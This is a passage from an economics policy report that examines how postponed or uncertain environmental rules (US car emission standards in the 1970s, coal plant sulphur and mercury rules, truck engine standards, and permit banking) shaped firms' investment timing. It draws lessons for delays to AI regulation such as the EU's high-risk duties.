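The national limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about half those for 1974. Ruckelshaus expected carmakers to meet them on most models without catalysts. He set the California limits so that every new passenger car sold there would need a catalyst, apart from cars with unconventional engines. Every maker that sold a full range in California had to mass-produce catalyst cars in each model line, but because the state accounted for about 10% of national sales, none had to risk its entire output.

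Ruckelshaus rejected a single national limit between these two levels, though it would have been simpler, because it would have burdened companies unevenly. A company with a slight technical lead might have met the limit with few or no catalysts, while a less advanced competitor might have needed them on most of its cars. The weakest companies would then have borne most of the risk, and the others would have learned little about making catalysts. California also had the country's worst smog, its own emission standards, and officials to enforce them.

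GM and Ford had themselves proposed special limits for California. The decision set such limits, but allowed only 9 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, where Ford had suggested 17. Both companies accepted that starting on a small scale might raise the price of a catalyst car, but by no more than $45.

The design also dealt with part of the problem Leventhal had raised. In a footnote, he had imagined interim standards that would require some percentage of the slowest maker's cars to match the leader's, to deny that maker a windfall. He doubted that Congress had intended such a scheme and expected it to be hard to run. Ruckelshaus achieved something similar by choosing a state instead of a percentage, so a company that had done little research still had to put catalysts on its California cars in 1975.

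Even with these conditions, the suspension allowed more pollution. EPA staff compared the effects of the interim and original limits in areas that needed extra traffic controls to clean up their air. They expected no measurable difference in hydrocarbon products in 21 of 26 areas. For carbon monoxide, they expected no measurable difference in only 7 of 25 areas, which implies that they expected one in the other 18.

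### How one year became six

Ruckelshaus wanted the industry to meet the original limits in 1976. By March 1975, according to *Auto Emissions* (Holden, 1975), carmakers had won two reprieves and were asking for a third. The limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were then due in 1977, but the carmakers really wanted a five-year freeze at the interim levels, starting that year. In January 1975, President Gerald Ford had offered them a five-year freeze at California's tighter levels in return for a pledge to improve fuel economy.

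In the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, five and six years after the original date. The EPA still waived the carbon monoxide limit for roughly a third of the petrol cars of model years 1981 and 1982, as Chen and colleagues report. Congress also replaced the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams, originally due in 1976, with a limit of 1.0 gram from 1981. The 0.4-gram limit took effect in 1994.

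The interim national limits of 1.5 grams for hydrocarbons and 15 grams for carbon monoxide, which Ruckelshaus had set for a single year, lasted for five. California reached the 0.41-gram limit for hydrocarbons in 1977, three years before the rest of the country. An interim requirement can evidently keep firms working towards the next deadline, but it can also become the standard if legislators keep postponing that deadline.

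### Evidence that the pressure worked

Carmakers introduced catalysts on a large scale in 1975, the year the law had originally required them. GM fitted them to 85% of its cars, according to Holden, even though the limits outside California did not require them on most models. GM had discovered that catalysts had a private benefit, better fuel economy. Earlier engines had to run less efficiently to keep emissions down, but with a catalyst cleaning the exhaust, engineers could tune them to use less fuel. The fuel savings more than covered the added cost.

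Holden used this to argue that Detroit's warnings deserved some scepticism, because GM had called catalysts on its 1975 models out of the question two years earlier. In the 1973 hearings, though, GM accepted catalysts for California and mainly objected to installing them everywhere in a single year. Its experience still suggests that firms may underestimate the private value of a safety measure until a rule makes them use it. The worked example assumes that a firm knows b before it decides, but a firm can learn from a small compulsory start that b is higher than it thought.

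Despite the delays, carmakers introduced a catalyst for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975 and a three-way catalyst, which also treats nitrogen oxides, in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). According to Johnson, catalysts needed a steady mixture of exhaust gases, which required sensors and electronic control, and by the 1990s engineers were using computers to manage the whole combustion process. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967.

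Patents are a more direct measure of research. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, studied firms' patent applications for emission control technologies from 1970 to 1998. They found that the strict standards led to more innovation, and that American firms became more innovative relative to their foreign rivals. This is good evidence that the regulation as a whole stimulated research, but it can't show whether firms would have done more if the dates had held, because there was no comparable group of firms whose deadlines stayed fixed.

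Car safety rules are the nearest comparison. In 1970 the federal road safety agency ordered the same makers to install automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later. Progress on safety was much more erratic than on emissions, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. They cite the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, who in 2002 attributed this to the EPA's greater credibility, since it needed an act of Congress to delay its standards while the safety agency could delay its own.

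That explanation fits the theory well but is a little too simple. The EPA could grant a one-year delay by itself, and did, and Congress granted several more years. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso also objected that Gerard and Lave paid too little attention to the technology, since car makers had to develop both systems with outside suppliers. The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who holds the power to postpone, but they make it plausible that a delay does less damage when it requires a public hearing or a vote than when an agency can grant it alone at any time.

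### What the slow firms gained

Chrysler is the clearest example of a firm that did less and received the same extension. In each of the three years after the 1970 law, it spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as Ford or GM. Per dollar of sales, it spent about a third as much. In 1972 it chose a catalyst supplier with little experience in the type Chrysler needed over one whose catalysts had the best test record. The price difference was about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus concluded that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money.

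Size explains part of the gap. Chrysler spent about as much as American Motors relative to its market share, and it devoted a similar proportion of its research budget to emissions as the other large makers. Ruckelshaus thought a company below a certain size might be unable to fund as much research. The result for the regulator was the same whether Chrysler was holding back or struggling.

To avoid rewarding such firms, the law allowed a suspension only for those that had made all good-faith efforts. Ruckelshaus found "with serious reservations" that Chrysler had met this condition. His deciding reason was that a finding of bad faith could force the company to close in 1975, greatly harming its workers and suppliers. The penalty was too severe to use even against a single company. A smaller penalty, such as a fee for each car above the limit, might have been easier to impose.

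At the hearings, Engelhard Industries, the supplier that lost the Chrysler contract, testified that Chrysler had turned it down partly because Engelhard had testified aggressively to the EPA the year before. Chrysler disputed this, and Ruckelshaus could not settle the question. If suppliers believe that they will lose customers by telling a regulator that a technology works, the regulator will hear mostly from firms that say it doesn't.

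Honda lost some of the advantage it had earned by developing an engine that burned fuel more cleanly inside the cylinders. Every Honda that the EPA tested easily met the original 1975 limits. Ruckelshaus estimated that other makers would need well over five years to convert their factories to the engine. He wrote that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if those makers had begun work on such engines early in 1971, though he admitted that this was easier to see in hindsight. He also argued that strict limits would let Honda show its strength in the market and push others to follow. His suspension weakened that pressure by letting competitors sell most models outside California without either a catalyst or a new engine.

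Delays can also drive away outside firms that develop the technology an industry needs to comply. In an earlier California programme, outside companies developed four emission control devices, and the car makers used none of them. Many of these developers then left the field because they considered the process too unreliable to justify further investment, according to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009). The delays also burdened cities. New York's environmental chief complained in 1975 of a "double standard", because cities still had to meet their own clean-air timetables while car makers received repeated delays.

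The record supports both readings, but for different parts of the standard. Carmakers met limits in 1975 that were half those of 1974, because the interim limits took effect on the original date and applied to every maker. The remaining cut took five or six years longer than Congress had planned, and during that time carmakers had good reason to expect that another request for delay would succeed. Postponing the standard without interim limits would probably have achieved much less in 1975, because it would have required nothing of Chrysler and given GM no reason to find out that catalysts saved fuel.

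## What power plants did when a rule might not be enforced

The evidence on American coal plants includes a comparison group, which the evidence on car makers lacked. In two cases since 2005, some plants had much more reason than others to think that a pollution rule might never apply to them. Economists have compared the two groups to estimate the effect of this doubt.

Doubt about enforcement could lead the plants to invest less in total, make the same investments later, or switch to measures they could stop at any time. A delay exposes the public to some extra years of risk, but if the investment never happens, the risk is permanent.

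### Plants that waited for a court

In May 2005 the EPA announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to reduce sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants in 28 eastern states. Coal plants already had to hand in one permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. From January 2010, plants in these states would have to hand in two per ton. Permits issued before 2010 could be saved and would still cover a full ton each, so plants had a reason to cut pollution immediately.

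Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area, argued in court that their emissions did not significantly affect air quality in other states, so the rule should not cover them. In December 2008 a federal appeals court agreed with Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas in the programme. For about three years, the court challenge gave plants in these states a better chance of avoiding the rule than plants elsewhere in the area had.

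A coal plant could comply by installing a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. Scrubbers are expensive to build but cheap to run, and they take one to two years to install. The plant could instead buy low-sulphur coal, usually on one-year contracts, or buy more permits. Both options have higher ongoing costs than a scrubber, but the owner can stop using them.

Dorsey compared the coal-burning units in the three states with units in the rest of the area and with units the rule never covered.

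| Group | Coal units | Had a scrubber in 2004 | Sulphur dioxide rate, 2004 | Sulphur dioxide rate, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Minnesota and Texas | 81 | 40% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Other states under the rule | 880 | 15% | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| States outside the rule | 200 | 42% | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Rates are in pounds per million British thermal units of heat. Source: Dorsey.

The average rate fell by 11% in the three states that sued and by 23% in the other states under the rule. Part of this gap arose because the plants in the three states were cleaner to begin with and had less left to cut. When Dorsey matched each exposed unit with units of similar age, starting emissions and distance from the main source of low-sulphur coal, the gap shrank somewhat but did not disappear. In the published version of the study, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), the exposed plants reduced pollution by 13%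 less on average and invested in fewer capital-intensive controls such as scrubbers.

Much of the missing investment came later, when many of the exposed plants switched to capital-intensive controls after the court upheld the rule. In the working version, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than other units under the rule to install a scrubber in 2010, about when one ordered after the December 2008 ruling would have been ready. In Minnesota, which had won its case, none of the nine units still without scrubbers installed one in 2010 or 2011.

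The evidence for a shift to reversible measures is weaker. The average sulphur content of coal at the exposed plants fell while the case was pending and rose again after the ruling, as the theory predicts. It stayed roughly constant at other plants. But the estimate is imprecise, and it is no longer statistically significant once Dorsey controls for fixed differences between plants.

The published study estimates the added compliance cost at $124 million. Plants in Florida and Texas paid for permits and cleaner coal when an early scrubber would have been cheaper. Plants in Minnesota gained from waiting because they avoided buying equipment they turned out not to need. Waiting was therefore not necessarily a mistake for an individual owner, even though it raised costs overall.

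The lawsuit also reduced the chance of regulation, which would have discouraged investment even if owners had expected to learn nothing by waiting. The surge in scrubbers in 2010 suggests that many owners had been waiting to see how the case would end. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because North Carolina and several utilities were challenging other parts of the rule at the same time, and in July 2008 the court at first ruled against the whole programme. Dorsey was therefore comparing plants facing more uncertainty with plants facing less, and a comparison with plants facing none might have shown a larger gap.

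The exposed group had only three states, so something else about them could explain part of the result. Dorsey found that their plants had not responded differently to an earlier sulphur rule, and that the gap remained among companies operating both in these states and elsewhere. Limiting the comparison to states with similar politics removed three quarters of the data. The estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

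Within Texas, doubt about enforcement had about three times as much effect on plants that sold electricity at market prices as on plants whose regulators set their prices. A regulated plant can often recover the cost of a scrubber from its customers, so it loses less if the scrubber proves unnecessary. AI firms are more like the plants that sold at market prices, because no regulator guarantees them a return on safety spending.

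### Estimating beliefs from choices

Dorsey knew which plants faced more uncertainty but not the probability that their owners assigned to enforcement. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2024), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, estimated this probability year by year for another rule, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standard. The EPA issued the final rule in 2012 and gave coal plants until 2015 to comply, though it widely granted extensions to 2016. Attorneys general from several states challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in 2014.

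The economists inferred what owners believed about enforcement from the timing of closures and equipment purchases at 310 generating units, all owned by companies that sold power at market prices. The federal rule was the first mercury rule for 217 of these units. The other 93 were in states that had already adopted their own. State legislatures had passed some of these state rules, and state agencies had written others with the owners of large plants, so the rules faced few serious legal challenges. The units in these states show how owners behave when they are nearly certain of enforcement.

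Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang first estimated each unit's yearly profit from electricity prices, fuel prices and the costs of running it. They then modelled the choice its owner faced each year, which was to install pollution equipment, close the unit, or carry on without equipment. In the last year before the deadline, carrying on was worth

Π + P × X + (1 − P) × βV.

Here Π is the year's profit and P is the perceived probability of enforcement. X is the owner's payoff from closing the unit, which is negative because closing is expensive. V is the expected value of a unit that never has to comply, and β, set at 0.95, discounts next year's value. A unit without equipment has to close if the rule is enforced but can keep running if it isn't, so a lower P usually makes staying open more attractive.

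The final step was to find the values of P that made the owners' actual choices most likely. If owners of units under the federal rule delayed closing them or installing equipment longer than profits and costs could explain, the estimate of P fell.

| Year | Units that installed equipment | Units that closed | Estimated belief that the rule would be enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 | 23 | 100% |
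| 2013 | 1 | 18 | 74% |
| 2014 | 2 | 7 | 43% |
| 2015 | 9 | 21 | Nearly 100% |

The table covers units under the federal rule. Source: Gowrisankaran and colleagues.

Only nine units acted in 2014, compared with 30 the following year. The estimated belief of 43% is below every threshold in the worked example for a rule that might be dropped, so a firm with those costs would have waited too. Belief then recovered in 2015, even though the EPA lost in the Supreme Court that year. The court sent the rule back for a better justification but left it in force, and owners still had to comply by 2016. Owners evidently cared about whether they would have to comply by the deadline, and the EPA's loss did not settle that.

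The individual percentages are much less certain than the pattern. The standard error for 2014 is 18 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 8% to 78%. When the economists assumed that equipment cost the same under the state and federal rules, the estimates for 2013 and 2014 fell to 62% and 30%, but belief still dropped for two years and then recovered. They also advise caution about the 100% for 2012, because it depends on assuming that owners never doubted the state rules, even in the year the rules were announced. Retirement plans provide some direct evidence that owners took the federal rule seriously at first. At the start of 2012, 8.6% of the units it affected newly reported plans to retire by 2015, compared with 1.4% of units under state rules.

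A more serious problem is that most of the state deadlines came earlier, when natural gas was more expensive and coal plants were more profitable. Under the state rules, 30 units installed equipment and 5 closed, compared with 14 and 69 under the federal rule. The model accounts for cheaper gas through its effect on profits, but other changes between the two periods could show up in the results as a change in belief.

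The model's cost estimates suggest that it may have left something out. It puts the cost of complying with the federal rule at $883 million per unit, though units earned an average of only about $17 million a year. The engineering figure that Dorsey used for scrubbers, $319 per kilowatt, implies about $78 million for a unit of average size. The federal rule could require more than a scrubber, but it is unlikely to cost eleven times as much. The larger figure probably includes other reasons why owners were reluctant to invest in coal. The pattern of beliefs may still hold, because it depends mainly on when owners acted.

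### Why an early answer would have increased pollution

In simulations by Gowrisankaran and colleagues, pollution was higher when power plant owners learned earlier whether the federal rule would be enforced. This is the opposite of what we would expect if doubt delays investment in pollution control. The simulations compared owners learning the outcome in 2012 with owners learning it in 2016. Both used a 79% chance of enforcement, which was the average belief over the four years.

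The early answer increased the units' expected profits by $1.39 billion, or 2.1%. Owners no longer bought equipment they didn't need or closed units they could have kept, and they could better time the required work. On average, 3.3% more units were still operating in 2016. But expected sulphur dioxide emissions over 30 years rose by 6.6%, causing between $652 million and $1.776 billion of damage. Whether the public would have gained overall depends on which damage estimate is right.

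Owners responded to this rule mainly by closing plants, and doubt about enforcement can lead an owner to close a plant as well as to put off buying equipment. The economists illustrate this with a plant that will need $200 million of equipment if a court upholds a rule. There is a 50% chance that the court will uphold it, and the owner has to decide before the ruling whether to close the plant. The expected cost of the rule is therefore $100 million. An owner who would otherwise earn $150 million from the plant keeps it open, because the expected gain is still $50 million. An owner who would otherwise earn $50 million closes it, because staying open would mean an expected loss of $50 million.

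Now suppose the court rules before the owners decide. Both plants close if the court upholds the rule and stay open if it doesn't, so each has a 50% chance of closing. The early ruling makes the more profitable plant more likely to close and the less profitable one less likely. Cheap gas had left many real coal plants near closure, so the second effect was larger. If closures had been unlikely, an early ruling would have reduced pollution.

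Learning early whether a rule will be enforced helps a weak plant survive only when the rule will not be enforced, which happened about one time in five in the simulation. The extra pollution therefore presumably came from those cases. A government that committed early to enforcement would remove the uncertainty without helping weak plants survive, so the simulation does not show that such a commitment increases pollution.

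Some AI products may resemble the weaker plant. A small company that earns little from a hiring tool in the EU may withdraw it if it thinks the high-risk duties will probably apply. Doubt about whether the duties will apply would then reduce the number of risky products on the market without adding any safety capacity. A large developer with a profitable model would lose much more by leaving, so doubt is more likely to delay its safety work than to make it withdraw.

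Owners in the model also had a competitive reason to install the equipment early. A unit that had it was less likely to close later, which could persuade rivals that competition would continue and they would do better to leave the market. An AI firm could gain something similar by showing customers that its product will remain legal after the deadline, but only if they believe there will be a deadline.

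### States that had repealed an earlier law

In both coal cases, owners could expect an answer by a certain time. Firms may also distrust a government because of how it handled an earlier law, and then they have no ruling to wait for. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied American states that required a share of their electricity to come from renewable sources. Companies invested less in new renewable plants in states that had passed and then repealed a law restructuring the electricity industry. Although the repealed laws were not renewable energy mandates, their repeal apparently made investors less confident that a mandate would last.

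*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a set of slides (Fabrizio, 2011), reports that 24 states passed restructuring laws between 1996 and 2001, and that eight later repealed them. In its preliminary figures, companies in states with no repeal added an average of 176 megawatts more renewable capacity per year after a mandate than before it, compared with 63 megawatts more in states with a repeal. A few large states could skew these simple averages, since yearly additions after a mandate ranged from 3 to 1,585 megawatts. A statistical model that compared each state with its own past also found a weaker response in states with a repeal.

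States that repeal laws may differ in other ways that discourage investors. Fabrizio checked for earlier differences in investment trends and for weaker mandates, and found neither. According to the slides, investment to meet demand from a state's own mandate was weaker after a repeal, but investment to meet regional demand was not. This suggests that investors were worried about the state's policy in particular, and less so when they could sell elsewhere. If AI firms react the same way, Colorado's repeal will make them slower to prepare for its next AI law, but mainly for work they can't use in other states or in Europe.

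It is unclear how much of the missing investment in the repeal states was only delayed. A plant owner in Texas could wait for a court ruling, but a wind company has no date on which it will learn whether it can rely on a state's policies. Some of the investment may therefore never have been made.

Doubt can also make companies invest sooner if they fear losing a benefit, whereas a firm that doubts a future duty has reason to wait. American wind farms received a federal subsidy that was repeatedly due to expire. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, found that this sped up investment, because developers wanted to build while the subsidy was still available. After one lapse, developers put the chance of renewal at only 30%. The rush led them to build at the wrong time relative to advances in turbine technology and demand for wind power. Chen estimated that removing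 the uncertainty would have been worth $5.9 billion to society.

### Companies that invested anyway

German power companies reacted to uncertainty less simply than the coal plants did. Hoffmann and colleagues found that they did not necessarily postpone investment when the EU's emissions trading scheme was uncertain. The study covered 80% of the country's power generation. According to *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), a summary from the publisher Wiley, companies were often more likely to invest early if they could combine the work with other investments.

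Similarly, an AI firm that is already rebuilding its test system for a new model could, at little extra cost, add the records a future law would require. It would have less reason to start a separate project for those records while the law was in doubt.

This case study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the companies would have invested more, or earlier, if they had known the rules. Their doubts were also milder. According to Dorsey, the uncertainty about the European scheme concerned how officials would set the emissions cap and how they might hand out permits in future. A company that expects to pay for its emissions, but doesn't know how much, can be fairly sure that cleaner equipment will be of some use. A Texas plant owner who expected the court to exempt the state could not be so sure about a scrubber. The German evidence is therefore compatible with the American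 evidence, and it applies best to AI duties whose details are unsettled but whose survival is not in doubt.

### How a lawsuit differs from a postponement

Coal plant owners had doubts because lawsuits could remove a rule altogether. As in the worked example, that possibility discourages early work much more than a short delay does. The coal studies therefore probably overstate the harm from a postponement that firms expect to be limited and not repeated. They are a better guide if firms see the delay as a step towards repeal, or if someone challenges an AI law in court, as xAI has done in Colorado.

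The effect of a postponement also depends on whether it has become law. While legislators are still debating it, as they were with the EU's high-risk duties until July 2026, firms are in much the same position as the plants in Florida and Texas. Once it becomes law, firms know the new date and have more time to meet it. If a court upholds a rule, firms that waited get no extra time unless the court or the regulator also moves the deadline.

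Firms can usually do more to influence a postponement than a ruling. Legislators considering a delay will ask how many firms are ready to comply, while a judge deciding whether the EPA had the power to include Texas has little reason to ask how many Texas plants have scrubbers. The coal studies do not measure how one firm's waiting encourages its competitors to wait, as it could among the car makers. They could therefore also understate how much safety work a possible postponement would delay in an industry with only a few large firms.

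## How steps, exemptions and early credits shift the timing of investment

Even when firms fully expect a rule to take effect on time, the way it is phased in affects when they invest. If it exempts equipment bought before the deadline, they may hurry to buy the old kind. If they can save credit for early cuts, they may make those cuts sooner than required. If a requirement rises every five years and stays flat in between, they have little reason to improve until the next rise is close.

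### Buying old trucks before a new standard

American emission standards for heavy trucks cover only new engines, so a haulage company that buys a truck shortly before a stricter standard begins can run it for its whole life without the new equipment. Companies that pre-buy in this way spend earlier, but on the equipment the standard is supposed to replace. The EU's exemption for AI systems already on the market could similarly tempt developers to release systems before the rules apply.

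Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, explained the rush with a model of the freight market. A company buys a truck if the truck's future profits at least cover its price. If a standard will make new trucks more expensive, companies will buy fewer of them afterwards and freight rates will rise. Existing owners will then earn the higher rate without having paid the higher price. Companies therefore buy extra trucks in advance, until the added capacity lowers freight rates enough to cancel the gain. The model predicts a bigger rush when buyers expect a bigger price rise, followed by a slump of equal size. Lower freight rates also push the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road sooner, so the rush could raise or lower pollution.

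The economists tested the model on the 2007 standard, which cut the limits for soot and nitrogen oxides by 90% or more. The EPA expected it to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while manufacturers and industry analysts predicted $7,000 to $10,000. The economists used monthly American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, from 1991 to 2015, and estimated normal sales from economic output, oil prices, the season and the year. In the seven months before July 2007, companies bought about 4,000 to 4,450 more trucks a month than this estimate. In the seven months after, they bought about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month over the whole period, so both the rise and the fall were close to a third of average sales.

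The study had no comparison group, because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time, Mexico followed soon after, and American car sales depend on different factors from truck sales. Oil prices also rose by 66% in 2007, which makes it hard to separate their effect from that of the standard. With a window of five months instead of seven, the estimates change to about 2,250 extra trucks a month before the standard and 9,500 fewer after it.

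There is conflicting evidence on the previous standard. Engine makers had agreed in a legal settlement to meet the EPA's 2004 limits from October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, found that production of heavy trucks in the United States and Canada was 20–23% higher in the six months before that date. They suggested that operators might have been buying trucks with cheaper, noncompliant engines. But Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong spike in sales in 2002 or around the 1998 and 2010 standards. They thought buyers had feared the 2007 engines more because the technology was unfamiliar as well as expensive.

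The main contrary study is *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022). The consultancy ERM produced it for three environmental groups: the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists. It mainly tested the claim that truck standards disrupt manufacturing jobs, so it measured employment as well as production and sales, and compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks. It found no sign of a pre-buy in employment around any of four standards. Employment was significantly below the expected level around the 2002 standard and after the 2014 one, but the report attributed this to other causes. For the 2002 standard, it found truck sales about 21% below the expected level in the six months when Lam and Bausell had found extra production.

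For 2007, the sales results look more like a pre-buy than the report's conclusion suggests. In the main model, sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38% above the expected level in the second half of 2006 but not significantly below it in the first half of 2007. Freeman and colleagues concluded that this was not a pre-buy, because a pre-buy should produce both a surge and a slump. When they looked only at Class 8 trucks over a longer period, they found both, with sales 45% above the expected level in 2006 and 23% below it in 2007. They attributed the slump to the coming recession, since truck sales usually fall before one.

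They also compared four earlier estimates, including two by the consultancies NERA and ACT Research and one from a study for the EPA.

| Study of the 2007 standard | Assumed start | Extra trucks before | Fewer trucks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERA (2008) | January 2007 | 119,000 in 24 months | 183,000 in 24 months |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | July 2007 | 32,000 in 7 months | 36,000 in 7 months |
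| Study for the EPA (2021) | January 2007 | None | About 15,400 in 6 months |
| ACT Research (2022) | April 2007 | 147,000 in 21 months | Not estimated |

The ACT Research figure covers Classes 6 to 8, the others Class 8 only. Source: Freeman and colleagues.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* points out that the two studies with the largest effects had industry funding. The studies also conflict on sales in the first half of 2007, which Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found to be unusually high and the EPA's study found to be unusually low.

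A recession can explain a slump in late 2007, but not the surge of 2006. Smith and Lockridge (2007), in *2007 Truck Market*, reported that the new rules had prompted many buyers to move purchases from 2007 to 2006, and that analysts put the number at around 55,000. A pre-buy in 2006 therefore seems likely, though nobody has measured it well, and a July 2007 start probably places the turning point too late. The lasting damage appears to have been small, since *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) found that these early purchases had minimal effects on emissions in 2022.

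Buyers don't rush to buy before a standard takes effect when the new equipment is worth having. Trucks of model year 2014 had to meet a greenhouse gas standard, and they used less fuel. An industry analyst told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that a truck driven 100,000 miles a year would save about 2,900 gallons annually, which easily justified a price increase of about $6,000. He thought fleets would rather delay a purchase to get the new model. In the worked example's terms, the private benefit b was large enough to reverse the incentive to buy early.

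### The 2027 truck rule

In January 2023 the EPA adopted a stricter nitrogen oxide standard for trucks from model year 2027. In 2025 buyers could not tell whether the new administration would keep it, and the American Trucking Associations asked for a four-year delay. *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that late in 2025 the EPA told the group it did not plan to grant the delay but would revise the rule. The industry expected the EPA to drop or postpone the requirement for longer warranties. The president of ACT Research estimated that this would reduce the added cost of a truck from $25,000 to about $8,000, so buyers would still have some reason to buy early, but less than before.

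Some fleets had already started buying early. Foodliner, which runs its own trucks, had begun bringing forward its 2027 purchases about three years earlier, and the fuel retailer Pilot ordered more trucks for 2026 so that it could order fewer for 2027. Managers at both companies wanted to avoid the first trucks with new technology. "Somebody else can work through the bugs," said Foodliner's vice president. The rush ended when manufacturers ran out of production slots for 2026, which had happened by that summer, as Fisher (2026) reported in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*.

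The EPA's proposal, published in July 2026, suggests that a regulator can keep a deadline but give up much of what it was meant to achieve. The proposal keeps the numerical limits (Guillén and Anchondo, *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*, 2026) but would scale back and postpone the requirements on warranties and on how long emission equipment must last (Domonoske, *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules*, 2026). The EPA estimates that this would save $4,130 to $6,152 per diesel engine. The proposal would also stop requiring engines to lose power when their emission controls fail. NRDC and seven other groups argue in *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that this would remove the main means of enforcing the limits.

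Another part of the proposal would let manufacturers keep producing current engines if they pay penalties. FleetOwner's *The Great EPA27 Engine Pivot* (2026) reports that truck makers disagreed about it. Those with compliant engines ready would presumably have lost the most, much as Ford would have from a late change to the 1975 car standards.

While the final rule remained unpublished, buyers stopped rushing to order and began to wait, because they did not know what a 2027 truck would cost. October is usually a strong month, but Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (2026) reports that orders were roughly half the historical average. In November, they rose to a record 57,100, although the rule was still not settled. Lockridge (2026), in *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November*, thought some fleets had given up waiting. De Lombaerde (2026), in *Class 8 truck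 orders soar after October swoon*, emphasised strong freight rates and pent-up demand. Both explanations could be true, because a company loses more by waiting when it could use a new truck profitably. Orders averaged about 35,400 a month across October and November, so the uncertainty seems to have delayed many purchases by weeks but prevented few.

### Saving permits for a stricter phase

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggested preventing a pre-buy by phasing in the standard or giving credit for early compliance. The Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from American power plants, did both. Its first phase began in 1995 and covered the larger and dirtier plants. The second began in 2000, with tighter limits and many more plants. Each permit covered one ton, and owners could save unused permits for later years.

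Suppose a plant emits 100 tons a year. It receives 100 permits in 1999 and 50 in 2000. In either year, cutting the first 30 tons costs $100 a ton and cutting the next 30 costs $300 a ton, because the plant uses the cheapest methods first. The discount rate is 10%.

| | Tons cut in 1999 | Tons cut in 2000 | Total cost in 1999 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without saving | 0 | 50 | $8,182 |
| With saving | 20 | 30 | $4,727 |

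If the plant cannot save permits, it gains nothing by cutting in 1999 and has to cut 50 tons in 2000, 20 of them by the expensive method. If it can save permits, it cuts 20 tons cheaply in 1999 and uses the 20 spare permits a year later. Either way, it emits 150 tons over the two years. Saving therefore brings cuts forward without increasing their total. The public gets cleaner air in 1999 but dirtier air in 2000 than it would without saving.

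The early cuts cost the plant $2,000 and save it $6,000 a year later, or $5,455 in 1999 money. If the government dropped the second phase, the saved permits would be useless to this plant, so cutting early pays only if the plant thinks the second phase has more than a 37% chance of being enforced. This threshold is much lower than the 79% in the worked example because the plant avoids later cuts that cost three times as much.

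Plants saved permits on a large scale. In 1995, by the EPA's count, the plants in the programme emitted about 5.3 million tons and held permits for about 8.7 million. By the end of 1999 owners had saved more than 11 million permits, roughly enough to cover all the plants in the second phase for one year. They later used some of these permits to emit more than their yearly allocation. Carlson and Burtraw (2019), in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, credit the option to save permits with bringing environmental improvement earlier than the law required.

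But the gap between permits and emissions overstates the effect of saving. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper in the Midwest, so some plants would have switched to it anyway. The government also gave bonus permits to some owners who installed scrubbers. These added to the stock, but not every one represented a ton that the plant had cut early.

The Clean Air Interstate Rule offered a larger reward for cutting emissions early. Permits issued before 2010 kept their full value, so an owner who cut one ton in 2009 could save a permit that covered as much as two issued a year later. Dorsey found that emission rates fell by 23% in the affected states that did not challenge the rule, before plants there needed two permits per ton. In states outside the rule, rates fell by about 7% over the same years. Saving permits does not explain the whole difference,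 because the affected plants were dirtier to begin with and some had to finish scrubbers before 2010 anyway.

Owners who relied on the reward eventually lost most of it. The price of a permit passed $1,500 at the end of 2005. After a court found the rule unlawful in 2008, the EPA wrote a replacement that used new permits and did not accept the saved ones. The old permits remained valid only for the Acid Rain Program, whose requirements plants could by then meet easily, and their price fell to a few dollars. Early-action credit encourages firms to move before a deadline, but firms that earn it stand to lose more if the government changes the programme.

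AI regulators would find early credits hard to copy, because credits depend on a countable unit. A ton of sulphur cut in 1999 is equivalent to a ton cut in 2000, but nobody has defined a unit of AI safety work that a developer could save for later.

### Five-year steps in Europe's car standards

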